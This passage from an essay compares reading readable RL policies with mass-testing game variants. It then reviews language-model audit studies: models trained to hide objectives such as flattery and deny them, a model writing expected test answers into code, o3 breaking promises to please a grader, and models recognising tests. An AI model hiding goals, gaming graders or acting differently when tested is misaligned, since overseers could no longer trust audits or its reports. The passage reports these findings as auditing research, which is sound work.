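If *k* is 8, the developer should deploy only agents that pass the audit. If *k* is 50, the developer shouldn't deploy even those. A faulty Pong agent does almost no harm, but a faulty vehicle controller could easily have a *k* far above 12. The same audit could therefore be adequate for a game but useless as the only check on a machine that can injure people.

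### Reading compared with testing many variants

Instead of reading the policy, a developer could run the agent in as many variants of the game as possible. This now takes little compute. With JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues can train a pixel agent in under an hour. Their main training curves took about 180 GPU hours, while evaluating the trained agents on the modifications took 2.

Mass testing can also reveal what an agent pursues, not just whether it fails. Brown and Young ran about 8.2 million test episodes in their maze experiments and, without reading any policy, worked out which colours and shapes each agent pursued. The same approach would work on a network of any size.

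For deep agents, variant testing also has the advantage of testing the network that the developer will deploy, rather than a tree that imitates it. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate explicitly that a black-box agent relies on a shortcut. This is a little too strong, since editing a network's internal values can also provide causal evidence.

#### What mass testing misses

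Mass testing has gaps too, because it covers only the changes that someone thought of. Brown and Young varied colour and shape, so their results can't show whether an agent also prefers objects in a certain corner. JAXtari's ready-made variants have the same limit. Developers can combine them, but the 25 changes to Kangaroo alone make up to 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, and none of these combinations will help if the relevant cue isn't among the 25.

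The other difficulty is false alarms, because an audit that searches through many possible causes will find some by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shows this for audits that look for features of test questions associated with a language model's errors. The experiment shuffled the errors so that no real association remained, yet in one setting the audit still reported at least one finding 22.6% of the time. Requiring each finding to hold up on separate data reduced this to 8.4%.

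Game testers can use the same remedy by repeating every apparent collapse with new episodes, but this removes only failures due to chance. A sound agent may fail a variant every time because the game is harder or the screen looks unfamiliar. Suppose 20% of sound agents fail any given variant for such reasons, and failures in different variants are independent. A developer who ran ten variants and rejected every agent that failed at least one would reject 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the sound agents. A more lenient rule would reject fewer of them, but it could approve a Pong agent whose only failure is in LazyEnemy.

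#### What reading adds

A tester can read the policy to judge which of these failures to take seriously. If the tree compares the two paddles, a failure in LazyEnemy is much more worrying than a failure when the ball changes colour.

Inspecting a policy can also reveal faults in situations that no test has produced. Marton argues that looking at the DistShift tree was enough to see that the agent hadn't learned the task, whereas a developer with an unreadable policy would need external methods or complex test cases. That example is weak, because the task already comes with a second layout to test on. The retrained tree is a better example, because a tester trying random rooms might take a long time to find the arrangement in which the agent walks forward without checking for lava.

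Reading a policy also leads to new game variants for testing. After Delfosse and colleagues used LazyEnemy to check one agent's tree, Blüml and colleagues could run it on six kinds of deep agent without reading any of their policies. Reading one policy thus helped test many others, which may be the strongest practical argument for doing it.

#### Using both

We can extend the earlier example to compare the two methods. Suppose mass testing catches 90% of flawed agents but also rejects 50% of sound ones. These rates are again invented, and the last row assumes that the two methods' errors are independent.

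| Check | Flawed agents that pass | Sound agents rejected | Flawed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Reading | 6 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Many variants | 2 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Both, rejecting on either | 0.6 | 44 | 1.6% |

Using both inspection and testing gives by far the safest set of approved agents, but it rejects more than half of the sound ones. It would work less well if the testers used only variants suggested by the policy readers, because the tests would probably miss any flaw that the readers missed. The variant library should therefore include changes that people chose without seeing any policy.

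A developer can recover some of the sound agents that readers reject by testing each objection before rejecting the agent. Suppose a variant built to test each suspicion confirms 90% of the real flaws and clears 90% of the sound agents. Of the 22 agents that the readers rejected, it would clear about 7 sound ones and 1 or 2 flawed ones. The flawed share of all approved agents would rise slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%, but almost all the false alarms would be eliminated. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on *k*.

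Developers should also keep the results of each audit, for example by adding every confirmed failure to a permanent set of tests, like the protected tasks that Cao and colleagues use in Kintsugi. A new agent would then have to pass LazyEnemy even if nobody on the team remembered why it was added. Developers would need to add new variants regularly to keep agents from being tuned to the existing tests.

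### Systems with no object list and no small tree

Most of the procedure works without decision trees. Developers of a larger system can still write down what the system should respond to, predict how it would behave if it responded to something else, and build a situation where the two would lead to different behavior. They can also plant flaws to measure how often their methods find them. But they can't read the whole policy, because it has no short list of named inputs and no tree small enough for a person to follow.

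Kintsugi makes some progress towards readable policies for harder tasks, such as household chores. But it needs a structured description of the objects in each scene and a set of ready-made skills. The readable rules don't cover perception or low-level movement, so inspecting the rules could miss a shortcut in either.

Research on language models is a useful comparison because researchers there have run blind tests with planted flaws, and such tests are missing for readable game policies.

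#### Blind audits of language models

In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, teams of researchers investigated a language model without knowing that it had been trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Blind audits can therefore succeed, but four attempts on one model can't establish a reliable success rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 99%.

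AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the test many times. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and the researchers trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

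The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write varied opening texts for the target model to continue, without looking inside the network. Tools that did look inside helped with some models but were less effective overall than the best tools that didn't. More capable investigators would probably find the behaviour more often, so the comparison between tools is more informative than the rates themselves.

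Two of the findings apply to reading policies. First, the hit rate depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 22.2% for the hardest type of model to 51.3% for the easiest, so a rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may be a poor guide to others. Second, the investigator sometimes had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool revealed internal features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone reading a decision tree could make the same mistake by seeing a test of the opponent's paddle without realising that it matters.

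Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an investigator wrongly flags a sound model. A version for decision trees should include sound agents from the start.

#### Separating what the grader wants from what people want

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, is the language-model experiment most similar to LazyEnemy. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers want will usually behave like one that tries to get a high score from the grader, since the grader is supposed to reward what the developers want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, just as ordinary Pong can't distinguish an agent that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent.

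The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

For a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model apparently became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as training went on.

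Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Their original method, which changed a model's beliefs about only one party at a time, couldn't tell the three apart. A model trained to please the leadership, for example, would infer that the leadership agreed with whichever party the documents described. The researchers solved this by giving two parties opposite preferences. Without models whose targets they knew, they might have trusted a test that didn't work. Nobody has checked LazyEnemy this way, on Pong agents known to follow the ball and others known to follow the paddle.

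Another problem is that language models, unlike Pong agents, can recognize a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the conflict in the prompt. The risk could grow with more capable systems. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that if detection gets worse as systems grow, audit results can stay the same while true alignment declines.

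### The disagreement over readable policies

Supporters of readable policies, such as Delfosse and colleagues, emphasize that other explanations can look reassuring when an agent is using the wrong cue, as the saliency maps did in Pong. Marton adds that anyone reading a directly trained tree is reading the policy the agent uses to act. Both arguments are convincing for small agents that act through the tree itself, because a reader can check every rule, including rules for situations that haven't come up yet.

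Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could use the same tools to steer an agent towards harmful behaviour. They expect inspection to reveal such misuse, but this may be too optimistic. Testing it would require measuring how often readers find faults that someone has tried to hide.

There are good reasons to doubt the value of policy inspection even in games. SCoBots are readable but still lost performance in many of the game variants that Blüml and colleagues tried, so readability doesn't make an agent robust. It helps only if somebody reads the policy, recognizes the fault and repairs it. Another reason for doubt is that in AuditBench, the best questioning tools found more hidden behaviours than the tools that examined the network. That evidence is less relevant to a small decision tree, whose rules are far easier to interpret than a language model's internal features.

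The objection about scale is harder to answer. A tree distilled from a large network probably leaves out much of what the network does if it is small enough to read, and a tree detailed enough to match the network is too large for anyone to check. Large networks therefore lack the main advantage of a readable policy, which is that people can inspect the same rules the agent follows.
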